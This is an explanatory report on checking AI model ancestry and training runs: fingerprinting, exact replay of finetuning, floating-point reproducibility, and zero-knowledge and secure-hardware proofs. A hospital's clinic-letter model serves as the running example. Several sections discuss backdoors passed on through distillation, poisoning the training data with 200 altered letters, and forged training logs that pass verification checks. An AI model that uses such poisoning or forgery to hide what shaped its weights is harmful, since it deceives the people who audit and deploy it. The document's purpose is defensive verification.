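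### Does distillation count as descent?

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The student may start from random weights, so it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Researchers disagree about whether distillation makes the teacher an ancestor of the student.

Hu and colleagues define a derived model as one made by further training or quantizing the base, not by training from scratch, so a distilled student that started from random weights would not count. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models among the relatives that Stemma should detect. Cisco's published definitions, the Model Provenance Constitution, limit descent to "a causal chain of weight derivation" but count distillation as an indirect form of it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), from Cisco's later research with the fingerprinting company VAIL, explains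 that this covers formal distillation but not training on text that another model wrote. The boundary is awkward because many developers call that kind of training "distillation" too.

The choice of definition changes the error rates. If Cisco's kit fails to link a student to a teacher whose weights the student never received, that is an error under Cisco's definition but correct under the one used by Hu and colleagues. If distilled models didn't count as relatives, every distilled model that Stemma linked to its teacher would be a false alarm.

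It also changes which models count as ancestors of the clinic-letter model. If another language model wrote half of the 20,000 letters, that model is not an ancestor under Cisco's rules, but it is under a definition that counts any training on another model's outputs. The distinction matters less for security. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially built backdoors passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation. The hospital group should ask the company to list any models that wrote training data, whether or not the company calls them ancestors.

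Cisco also sets a high standard of proof. It requires official documentation, a direct check of the model files or an authoritative outside analysis, and treats two models as independent when the evidence is unclear. That standard makes sense when the aim is to accuse a publisher of breaking a licence. But a hospital checking for a parent with a known backdoor has more to lose from missing a real link than from investigating a false one, so it should investigate on weaker evidence.

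### Qwen ancestry behind an NVIDIA label

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company finetunes it and releases it under its own name. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which variously start from Alibaba's Qwen weights, Meta's Llama weights or NVIDIA's own. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen. They measured similarity with Cisco's kit, which compared weights, and VAIL's method, which compared behaviour.

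| Weights that the Nemotron models started from | Qwen share of nearest neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of nearest neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. But the difference is modest for Cisco's kit, which used only 15 neighbours per model. A share of 20.9% is about three Qwen models out of 15, when chance would give about two. Individual models also overlapped with VAIL's method, where the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models that started from Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those that started from NVIDIA's own weights. A recipient could not reliably classify a single model from this share.

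NVIDIA had already documented the Qwen ancestry, and the researchers used that documentation to sort the models. The study therefore did not uncover a secret, though the headline of Townsend's (2026) coverage, *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, might suggest that it did. Someone who looked only at NVIDIA's name, without reading the documentation, could have missed the ancestry. Cisco has a commercial interest in persuading companies to check their models more closely, but it has published the kit's code and fingerprint database, so others can test the weight comparison.

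The study also doesn't show that a Qwen-based model is unsafe, or that Alibaba has any access to it. Cisco says in its summary that who runs the model determines who can see a user's prompts or update the model, whatever its ancestry.

### The right parent and an unknown finetune

Most of these tests measure similarity, which is the same in both directions, so a high score can mean that the suspect came from the candidate, that the candidate came from the suspect, or that both came from a third model. Release dates and documentation usually show which came first, but it can still be hard to tell whether the later model was finetuned from the earlier one or both were finetuned from the same base.

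Even when the parent is certain, the result provides almost no information about the finetuning. Suppose the clinic-letter company trained one adapter on its honest letters and another on the set with the 200 altered letters from the earlier example. Both models would descend from the declared base, and every test described here should confirm it. Finding the difference between them would require comparing each model with its base or checking the training run.

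## Replaying the finetuning run

The clinic-letter company could show which letters it trained on by letting someone else repeat the training run. The verifier would start from the same base model and run the declared code on the declared letters in the declared order. If this produces exactly the released adapter, nothing undeclared can have shaped its weights. If the company had secretly trained on the set with the 200 altered letters, the repeated run would produce a different adapter from the released one.

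A match proves that the declared inputs lead to the released weights, though it doesn't prove what happened on the company's computers. For the hospital group this is just as good, because it will use only the weights.

But the replayed weights have to match exactly, and ordinary training software often produces slightly different weights on each run. A verifier who tolerates small differences could also miss small forgeries.

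### What the company has to release

A model card describes a training run too loosely for anyone to repeat it. For example, in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to recognise unsafe prompts, with rank 16 and alpha set to 64. The original version of LoRA divides alpha by the rank to get the scaling factor *s*, which would be 4 here. Alderete and colleagues used a later variant that divides alpha by the square root of the rank, which gives 16. A reader could not work out which scaling factor was used from a card that listed only the rank and alpha.

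Naming the dataset leaves similar gaps. Their data came from Aegis 2.0, a public collection with 30,007 training rows, but they removed 911 rows with redacted prompts and one with an empty prompt. A verifier who read only "trained on Aegis 2.0" would not know to remove those rows.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a model's weights, from the code and data down to compiler versions, GPU drivers and the random numbers the software draws. For the clinic-letter run, the company would have to release the following.

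| Item | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the base files, and the precision at which the software loaded them | A different base or different rounding changes every later step |
| The 20,000 examples as tokens, with the order in which the run used them | Each step depends on which 32 examples were in its batch |
| Training code and settings, including how the learning rate changed over time | The card's summary fits many different runs |
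| The seed and the starting adapter | The thin matrix *A* starts from random numbers |
| Software versions, GPU model and number of GPUs | All of these affect rounding |
| The state of the run every 50 steps, and a hash after each step | The verifier can start partway through and find the first step that differs |
| The script that made the released file | Training may keep 32 bits per weight where the release has 16 |

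The "state of the run" includes both the adapter and the state of the optimizer, the part of the software that calculates how far to move each weight. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and the verifier needs them to compute the next step.

Hatta points out that a user who rebuilt a model from all 17 components required by the most complete tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework might still get different weights.

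### Why identical inputs can give different weights

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. FP16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 11 binary digits. Its largest value is 65,504, and near that value it can represent only every 32nd whole number. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use this format to add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in two different orders:

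- (65,504 + (−65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second calculation, −65,504 + 1 should give −65,503, but FP16 can't store that number, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504. Because of this rounding, floating-point addition is not associative.

Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and every entry in the resulting matrix is a long sum. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and then adds their partial results. How it splits and adds them depends on the GPU model, the size of the batch and the number of GPUs sharing the work. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two further complications. Some operations add partial results in whatever order the processors finish, so the order can change between runs on one machine. The software may also time several versions of an operation and pick the fastest,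 and the versions add in different orders.

Even when the order is the same, differences in rounding can change the result. Many chips can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, that rounds once at the end. They can also multiply and then add, which rounds twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201, so the fused instruction gives 0.0001. If the computer rounds the product to 1.02 first, the answer is 0. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that which method a compiler uses varies by chip. Apple's GPUs also replace numbers very close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them.

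Random numbers cause larger differences. CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each use a different random number generator, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each. The clinic-letter run uses random numbers to fill the starting matrix *A* and to shuffle the letters, so a verifier with different hardware could begin training with a different matrix and a different letter order.

The number of GPUs can also change the batches, because ordinary data-loading software divides the examples among the GPUs. If the company trained on two GPUs and the verifier has one, the same 20,000 letters may be loaded in a different order, even with the same seed.

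Rounding differences start tiny but affect every later training step. This could be how models that Chang and colleagues pretrained from the same seed ended up behaving almost as differently as models from different seeds. An adapter trained for 1,875 steps on a finished base model would probably drift much less than a model pretrained from scratch, but a hash comparison fails if even one bit differs.

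### The same machine or any machine

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it gives identical bits on different kinds of hardware, such as an NVIDIA GPU and a CPU.

Most training software has a deterministic mode. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly use deterministic training as standard, although it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Rhyner and colleagues list a much lower overhead of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core. Deterministic training also works at the largest scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training system as deterministic from end to end.

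For a small adapter, determinism may be all the hospital group needs. The group can rent the GPU model the company used and install the same software versions. The company should try this on a second machine before it promises a match, because PyTorch's guidance, as Hatta summarises it, covers only a given platform and release. In a few years, though, the GPU model may be hard to rent, and the old software may not run on its successor.

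### Checks that tolerate small differences

Early proposals accepted that a replay would not match exactly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted model owners to be able to prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. The owner logs the weights at regular intervals, together with the examples used in each batch. The verifier loads one logged state *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* steps and obtains *W*′ₜ₊ₖ. The log passes if

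*d*(*W*ₜ₊ₖ, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ,

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for hardware noise. To save time, the verifier can check only the few largest changes in each epoch, because Jia and colleagues expected forged logs to contain large jumps. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included some of the same researchers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this was wrong. They forged logs that passed the check, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. One weakness is the tolerance, δ. Nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so the verifier can't set δ tightly enough to exclude forgeries without also rejecting genuine logs, and a forger can hide false steps within it. The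 other weakness is that the verifier checks only the largest changes, so a forger can arrange the log so that only harmless steps are checked.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a simpler reason for doubt. A distance reduces millions of differences to one number, so many different sets of weights can fall within the same tolerance. An approximate match therefore does not identify a single training history. For the clinic-letter adapter, altering a few letters could change the result of one step by less than δ.

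*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the idea to regulating large training runs. It proposed that developers keep their training code, the sequence of batches and periodic snapshots of the weights in case a regulator asked for them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two checks, which they called proof-of-training-data. In the first, the developer commits to the random seed before training. This would stop the clinic-letter company from training with fifty seeds and declaring only the one whose results it liked. The second check uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recently seen examples unusually well. If a snapshot shows no such effect for the batch logged just before it, the log is suspect.

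Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught every attack known at the time from work on proof-of-learning. Donaghy and colleagues object that such checks give only probabilities, while a few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. A check that confirms that 99% of the declared data is where it should be could still miss the poisoned examples.

### Open-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

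In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, so that outsiders could replay every step of its training and check for an exact match. Gensyn pretrained the model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about four weeks. The method also applies to finetuning, because it doesn't depend on the starting weights.

Gensyn's RepOps library does the arithmetic. It performs every sum in one fixed order on all hardware and never uses the fused instruction. It also replaces numbers very close to zero with zero on all hardware, because Apple's GPUs already do this. Its random number generator calculates the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the result is the same however many processors share the work.

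The training text forms a single sequence of numbered windows, *W*₀, *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, each 4,097 tokens long. The seed and the lists of source files fully determine this sequence. The software then divides it among the GPUs. With *R* GPUs, GPU number *r* takes window *W*ₘ if *m* leaves remainder *r* when divided by *R*. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU reads a window but not which windows belong to a step.

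After every step, the software hashes the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients (the weight changes computed from that step's data). Gensyn also published the full state every 100 steps. To replay a step on one device, the audit program does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. It adds their gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did, updates the weights, and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

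The run gave Gensyn some practical evidence that replay works. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven segments, each restarted from an earlier saved state. Some steps therefore ran twice, and Gensyn used their hashes to validate the restarts. However, Rhyner and colleagues note that Donaghy and colleagues report no replay on a different number of devices. The case for the one-device audit therefore rests more on a detailed design and a public program than on published results.

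Nobody will replay the whole run on one machine. Extrapolating from the speed Gensyn measured on eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay all 400 billion tokens. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps, but their checks will cover the whole run only when they have checked every step.

The method is also slow for the publisher. Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimised PyTorch version of the same training. "Node" here means a machine with eight GPUs, and the speeds exclude hashing.

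| Version | Tokens per second, one node | Slowdown | Tokens per second, six nodes | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | – | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 12.2× | 129,100 | 8.8× |
| RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 6.8× | 217,500 | 5.2× |

The slowdown is smaller on six nodes mostly because PyTorch loses more speed on the cluster's slow network. Hashing after every step, as the real run did, raises the six-node slowdown from 5.2 to about 6.7. The 8-bit version also made the model worse, with a final average prediction error about 0.2 nats above that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. These are Gensyn's own figures, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how slow its library is.

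RepOps is proprietary, which weakens the audit. If the library contained an error or a hidden change, it would affect the original run and every replay in the same way, and the hashes would still match. During development, part of Gensyn's 8-bit attention code wrongly returned gradients of zero, a fault that a replay would have reproduced. The company noticed it only because another number kept growing. Auditors would learn more from a second, independently written library that produced the same bits.

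### Cheaper ways to get identical bits

RepOps fixes the order of addition, but CertiSum makes the order irrelevant. It works for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is a small multiple of a power of two. Two rows of such numbers can be written as *x*ₖ = λ*a*ₖ and *y*ₖ = μ*b*ₖ, where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are whole numbers and λ and μ are powers of two. Multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding up gives λμ Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ. The GPU adds in a 32-bit format that stores whole numbers up to 2²⁴ exactly. So if

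Σ |*a*ₖ*b*ₖ| < 2²⁴,

no partial sum ever needs rounding, and every order gives the same answer. In a test on educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the results. CertiSum checks this condition cheaply and uses slower, exact arithmetic where the check fails.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got bit-identical results. On larger inputs, their method made each training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than ordinary MXFP4 training. That is a far smaller slowdown than with RepOps, but the method works only for MXFP4, so a finetuner who wants 16-bit training can't use it.

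With Hawkeye, the company trains at full speed with its usual software, and the verifier does the extra work of imitating the company's GPU on a CPU. NVIDIA doesn't publish exactly how its GPUs add, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by multiplying chosen matrices and looking at the last bits of the answers. An Ampere GPU adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight. A newer Hopper GPU adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit. Both cut off surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

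The imitation matched the real GPUs bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. But it covers only matrix multiplication so far, not attention or a complete model. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took about 50 seconds on an Apple processor. At that rate, the matrix multiplications in one step of the clinic-letter run would take about six and a half days, and those in the whole run about 33 years. Badash and colleagues leave a faster GPU version for later work, so for now Hawkeye is practical only for checking individual multiplications.

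### Settling a dispute over one operation

If two parties have repeated the whole run and disagree about the result, checking a single operation can be enough to decide which of them is right. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that lets a client with little computing power do this. For example, the hospital group might hire a second firm to repeat the clinic-letter run and find that the firm's adapter has a different hash from the company's.

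1. The company and the firm each send the hashes of about 20 evenly spaced states. The group looks for the last one on which they agree, which narrows the dispute to about 94 steps.
2. Both rerun that stretch and send hashes of more closely spaced states. Two more rounds like this narrow the dispute to a single step.
3. For that step, both send hashes of what went into and came out of each operation, and the group finds the first operation on which they differ.
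4. The group repeats that operation itself and rejects the result of whoever got it wrong.

The company and the firm each rerun less than 6% of the training to settle the dispute. The group's share takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

The procedure finds the right answer if at least one of the two is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes agree and there is nothing to dispute. The group should therefore choose the second firm itself rather than accept one the company suggests.

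Two honest parties must also get identical bits, or one of them would be wrongly judged to have cheated. To ensure this, Arun and colleagues use an early version of RepOps, which works on one GPU at a time and only with 32-bit numbers. With it, LoRA finetuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer than ordinary 32-bit training. This is a much smaller slowdown than the 12.2-fold one in the Open-1B measurements, but it understates the slowdown for most finetuners, who use 16-bit training, which is much faster than 32-bit.

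### How many steps to check

A verifier who can't afford a full replay can check some steps at random. Suppose that *m* of the run's *N* steps are false and the verifier checks *k* different steps. There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose *k* steps out of *N*, all equally likely. In C(*N* − *m*, *k*) of them, every chosen step is honest and the verifier notices nothing. The chance of catching at least one false step is therefore

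*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*).

With one false step, this simplifies to *k*/*N*. For the 1,875 steps of the clinic-letter run, it gives the following.

| False steps | Steps checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 10.0% |
| 94 | 60 | 95.7% |
| 516 | 10 | 96.0% |

The last row describes a careless fraud, in which the company declares the honest letters but trains on the set with 200 altered ones shuffled in at random. About 27.5% of batches, or 516 steps, would then contain at least one altered letter, so ten checks would probably expose the fraud.

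A company could fake a finetuning run by falsifying only one step. For example, it could replace the adapter with a completely different one between steps 1,000 and 1,001, then continue honestly. A verifier who checks a tenth of the steps would miss this nine times out of ten. The verifier would probably notice such a large jump by also comparing the sizes of the changes, but the forgeries by Fang and colleagues show that a clever company can plan for that check.

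Random checks also work only if the company publishes the hashes of all the states before the verifier chooses the steps. Otherwise the company could prepare a false record for just the steps the verifier picks.

Checking single steps is also impractical because the company saved only every 50th state. To check step 1,030, the verifier needs the state after step 1,029, so it would have to start from the state saved at step 1,000 and replay 30 steps. Checking 188 random steps spread over the run would mean replaying nearly all of it. Checking whole stretches of 50 steps is more practical. The run has 38 of these, including a shorter one at the end. Checking four at random takes about a tenth as much compute as a full replay and has a 10.5% chance of catching a single false step.

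### What a full replay would cost

This adapter is small enough that the hospital group can replay the whole training run instead of sampling parts of it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run needs 6 × 8 billion × 60 million, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Gensyn's PyTorch comparison reached 40.5% of that on one node. At that speed, the replay takes about 7,100 seconds, or 2 GPU-hours. If reproducible arithmetic makes it 12.2 times slower, it takes about 24 hours on one GPU. In deterministic mode on the company's GPU model, it would take a little over 3 hours with the largest slowdown that *DASH* reports.

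These figures are rough. LoRA training skips some of the work for the frozen base weights and needs closer to four operations per parameter than six, which would cut the time by a third. A small run with short examples may use the GPU less efficiently than Gensyn's did. The 12.2-fold slowdown comes from pretraining a much smaller model.

Storage is not a problem either. At 32 bits each, a trained weight and its two running averages take 12 bytes. One saved state of the 41,943,040 adapter parameters therefore takes about 503 megabytes. Saving every 50 steps and at the end gives 38 states, or about 19 gigabytes. Saving every step would take about 940 gigabytes. If the company had finetuned all 8 billion weights, one saved state would take 96 gigabytes and all 38 would take about 3.6 terabytes.

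So the main obstacle for the clinic-letter company is the patient data in its letters, rather than the cost. The verifier has to train the model on the letters, so someone outside the company needs access to them unless the replay runs inside secured hardware that keeps them hidden.

### Harmful letters replay perfectly

A full replay would rule out secret training data and later editing of the weights, but it would not show that the declared data is harmless. If the company includes the 200 altered letters in the set it declares, every step and the final adapter will still match. The hospital group would then have the letters and might notice that one manufacturer's drug keeps appearing with one diagnosis, but only if someone read them with that in mind. Reading the data would not reveal traits passed on by subliminal learning.

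The replay also starts from the base model without checking it. If the base already contains a backdoor, the replayed model may well contain it too.

The audit by Donaghy and colleagues lets an auditor be certain which texts a model learned from. But nobody can yet work out everything a model will have learned just by examining its training texts, even for 20,000 letters, let alone 400 billion tokens. The paper therefore goes too far when it says the audit lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model.

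## Verifying a training run whose data or weights stay private

The clinic-letter run takes little compute to repeat, but the company can't hand patients' letters to an outside verifier. A firm that trains on customer emails or bank transactions has the same problem. If the company sells its model only through an API, it will want to keep the adapter private too.

There are two ways to verify a training run while keeping its data or weights private. The company can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. Or it can run the training, or a replay of parts of it, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of isolated hardware that Tinfoil uses to serve models. Some designs combine the two. All of them lose one advantage of an open replay, which is that outsiders can read the letters in the training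 data and notice anything odd about them.

### Proving each training step

A zero-knowledge proof of training starts with commitments, which are short values, similar to hashes, that the company publishes in advance. A commitment reveals nothing about the data behind it, and the company can't later find different data that fits it.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system that proves a whole LoRA run. For the clinic-letter adapter, it would work as follows:

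1. The company publishes a hash of the base model, a commitment to the letters, and a hash of a manifest that lists the training settings. The commitment is the root of a tree of hashes, with one leaf for each letter. Each leaf also covers the letter's source, licence and preprocessing.
2. A sampler picks 32 letters for each step. In public mode, the choice follows from a published seed, so anyone can work out which leaves each step used. In private mode, the choice stays hidden, and the company proves only that every letter it used is in the tree.
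3. For each step, the company proves that the new adapter follows from the old one, the batch and the settings in the manifest. Each proof includes hashes of the adapter before and after the step. This links the steps in a chain, so the company can't skip or reorder them.
4. The software merges the step proofs in pairs, then merges the results, until a single certificate covers the whole run.
5. The hospital group checks the certificate against the values published at the start.

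The proof represents a training step as a long list of equations between whole numbers, and the company shows that it knows hidden values satisfying them all. Since training uses fractions, the system scales each number up and rounds it, and it replaces functions such as exponentials with approximations from a table. A step passes if its results are within a stated tolerance of the exact ones. These approximations made the finetuned models slightly worse, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) by 2–3%.

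When Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed the learning rate or an optimizer setting partway through a run, the proof failed. The system can also enforce quotas. The company could prove, for example, that no clinic supplied more than a tenth of the letters in any epoch, without showing which letters it used. But the quota proof relies on source labels that the company attached itself.

The table gives the reported costs for training on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

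| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Size of one step's proof | 220 KB | 236 KB |
| Time to check the final certificate | 0.181 seconds | 0.183 seconds |

At the rank-16 speed, proving all 1,875 steps of the clinic-letter run would take about 16 hours on a server with several GPUs. The final certificate would be about 4 megabytes, and the hospital group could check it on a laptop.

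That would be a remarkable result for a model with 8 billion parameters, but Akgül and colleagues don't name the model they finetuned or give its size. Their figures are also hard to reconcile with other work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed up to 15 minutes to prove the calculation of a single token by a 13-billion-parameter model. Each training step in Akgül and colleagues' work covers 64 sequences and includes the backward pass that computes the gradients. Training only an adapter doesn't avoid most of this work, because the text still has to pass through the frozen base weights. The model may have been very small, or the proofs may cover less of the calculation than the description suggests.

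A smaller discrepancy is that an epoch of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 has 3,125 steps, but the reported epochs have 10,000. The design usefully describes what a complete proof would have to contain, but its resource requirements need to be confirmed on a named model.

Like an open replay, even a flawless certificate would not reveal the 200 altered letters if the company had included them in the declared set.

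### Proving only how the weights changed

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, leave the training run out and prove something much narrower. The publisher of the base and the finetuner each commit to their weights. The finetuner then proves a limit on the difference between them, Δ. There are three kinds of limit:

- the overall size of Δ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε
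- the rank of Δ is at most *r*
- at most *k* entries of Δ are not zero

The proof for rank relies on the fact that a matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* products of a column and a row. The entries of Δ become the coefficients of a polynomial, *P*(*X*, *Y*) = Σ Δᵢⱼ*X*ⁱ*Y*ʲ. If the rank is at most *r*, this polynomial splits into *r* simpler products:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *f*₁(*X*)*g*₁(*Y*) + … + *f*ᵣ(*X*)*g*ᵣ(*Y*).

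The finetuner commits to the polynomials on both sides. The verifier then picks a random point (*x*, *y*), and the finetuner proves the value of each polynomial at that point. If the rank of Δ is higher than claimed, the two sides are different polynomials, which agree at very few points. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with *x* and *y* each drawn from about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, the chance of picking a point where they agree is below 2⁻²⁴³.

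For a matrix of that size and a rank limit of 8, the proof takes 28.6 seconds to generate and is 2.2 kilobytes. At the same speed, proving the rank of the change in every matrix of the clinic-letter model would take a little over three hours. Shang, Yu and Chen also tested a LoRA finetune of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which passed with a rank limit of 8 and failed with a limit of 4. Their prototype simulates some of the cryptography, so a real system's timings would differ.

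The proof of small size looks weaker than its reported results suggest. It gives every entry of Δ a random sign, adds up the entries, and repeats this 40 times. The verifier rejects the model if any of the 40 sums exceeds a threshold, which is about 4.4ε under the published formula and settings. If the change is 1.5 times the permitted size, each sum has only about a 0.3% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the 40 sums together should catch about one violation in eight. Shang, Yu and Chen report catching 498 out of 500, perhaps because the prototype used a lower threshold. With the published threshold, the change would have to be about 2.4 times the permitted size for a 95% chance of detection.

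If the company releases its adapter as a separate file, the hospital group can read the rank from the file and needs no proof. The proof would be useful if the company kept the adapter private and served the model through an API.

### Small changes with large effects

A limit on the weights says little about behaviour. Shang, Yu and Chen acknowledge that they limit only how the weights change, and they ran no behavioural tests. They do mention one mathematical connection. If a model's output can change by at most *L* times as much as its weights do, then

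‖*f*(*x*; *W*\*) − *f*(*x*; *W*₀)‖ ≤ *L*ε,

where *W*₀ stands for the base weights, *W*\* for the finetuned weights, and *f*(*x*; *W*) for the output on prompt *x*. But *L* can be so large for a deep network that the limit rules out almost nothing.

A small change in output can also do harm. Suppose the base model starts its answer to a dangerous request by refusing 51% of the time and by helping 49% of the time. A shift of two percentage points makes it more likely to help than to refuse.

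In the earlier experiments, a rank-1 adapter made a model misaligned, while random weight changes as large as a harmful finetune's had no detectable effect. So neither low rank nor small size distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones. If the company trained a second adapter on the set with the 200 altered letters, that adapter would satisfy the same rank limit as the one trained on the unaltered set.

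The proofs can still catch a publisher who claims to have trained a small adapter but has really retrained the whole model or replaced it with another.

### Training inside secured hardware

A TEE lets a verifier check which program ran on someone else's computer. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, use Intel's version, SGX, which works in four steps:

1. As the processor loads a program into the isolated region, it hashes the program and its starting memory. This hash is called the measurement.
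2. The program does its work, such as training a model, and hashes its inputs and outputs.
3. The hardware produces a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the program's results. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of a program it has inspected or that someone it trusts has approved.

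This process is called remote attestation, because the verifier can be anywhere. Laminator, a system by Duddu and colleagues, uses it to build model cards from signed results. One program might measure the share of women in a dataset, while another trains a model and records the hashes of the data, settings and finished weights. Each program outputs its result in the format of a model card's header. The verifier's software checks the signatures and assembles the results for each model into a "verifiable property card". Laminator can also run accuracy tests and attest that a particular answer came from a particular model.

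A program can't establish some of the statements on a model card, such as where a dataset came from or whether it suits the task. Someone the verifier trusts has to certify those.

For the hospital group, the most useful feature may be a program's ability to count things in letters the group isn't allowed to read. The program could tabulate how often each manufacturer's drug appears with each diagnosis and release only the totals. That table could expose the 200 altered letters, but only if somebody thought to request it. Laminator already takes a similar measurement, the distribution of race or sex among records with a particular label.

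Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time and 2.05% to the time for measuring a dataset, compared with doing the same work inside the TEE without attestation. That work is itself slow on an ordinary processor, where training a text classifier with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours. The largest model Duddu and colleagues tested had 14.7 million parameters, and the clinic-letter base model has more than 500 times as many.

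Newer GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 have TEEs of their own, and Duddu and colleagues plan to support them. The clinic-letter base takes 16 gigabytes, so one such GPU should hold it with room for adapter training. Running the whole job on that GPU would probably be simpler than using a zero-knowledge proof.

### Replaying samples of a larger run

Larger models may not fit in a TEE, especially during training, which needs extra memory for gradients and optimizer state. Jin and colleagues address this with AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a provider to finetune a model on their data. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and uses a TEE only afterwards, to replay parts of the run.

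AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. With four layers and eight steps per block, a 1,875-step run on a 32-layer model has 1,880 blocks. The provider stores and hashes the values at the edges of each block. These are the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers at every step, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each group of steps. Everything inside a block follows from these values, so the TEE can replay one block without loading the rest of the model.

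The provider sends the hashes to the customer, who should wait until training has finished before choosing blocks to check. For each chosen block, the TEE confirms that the stored values match their hashes. It then repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored ones, allowing for small rounding differences.

The provider computed the hashes itself, so on their own they prove only that it hasn't changed the records since. The replay adds evidence because each block starts from values that neighbouring blocks produced. These values ultimately come from the base model, whose hash the provider published before the contract, and from the customer's data.

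The table shows the resources this requires with four layers and eight steps per block. SGD is a simpler optimizer than AdamW and stores less. The storage figures are for 2,048 training examples.

| Model and method | Extra training time | Storage | TEE time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights, SGD | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights, AdamW | 33% | 207 GB | 83 seconds |
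| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 16% | 115 GB | 34 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, all weights, SGD | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 13% | 151 GB | 41 seconds |

The extra training time is modest, but the storage requirement is large. The clinic-letter run processes 60,000 examples over three epochs. At the storage rate for LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter model, it would need about 3.4 terabytes, compared with 19 gigabytes for the saved states in an open replay. Checking every block would take about 36 hours in one TEE, though several TEEs could split the blocks between them.

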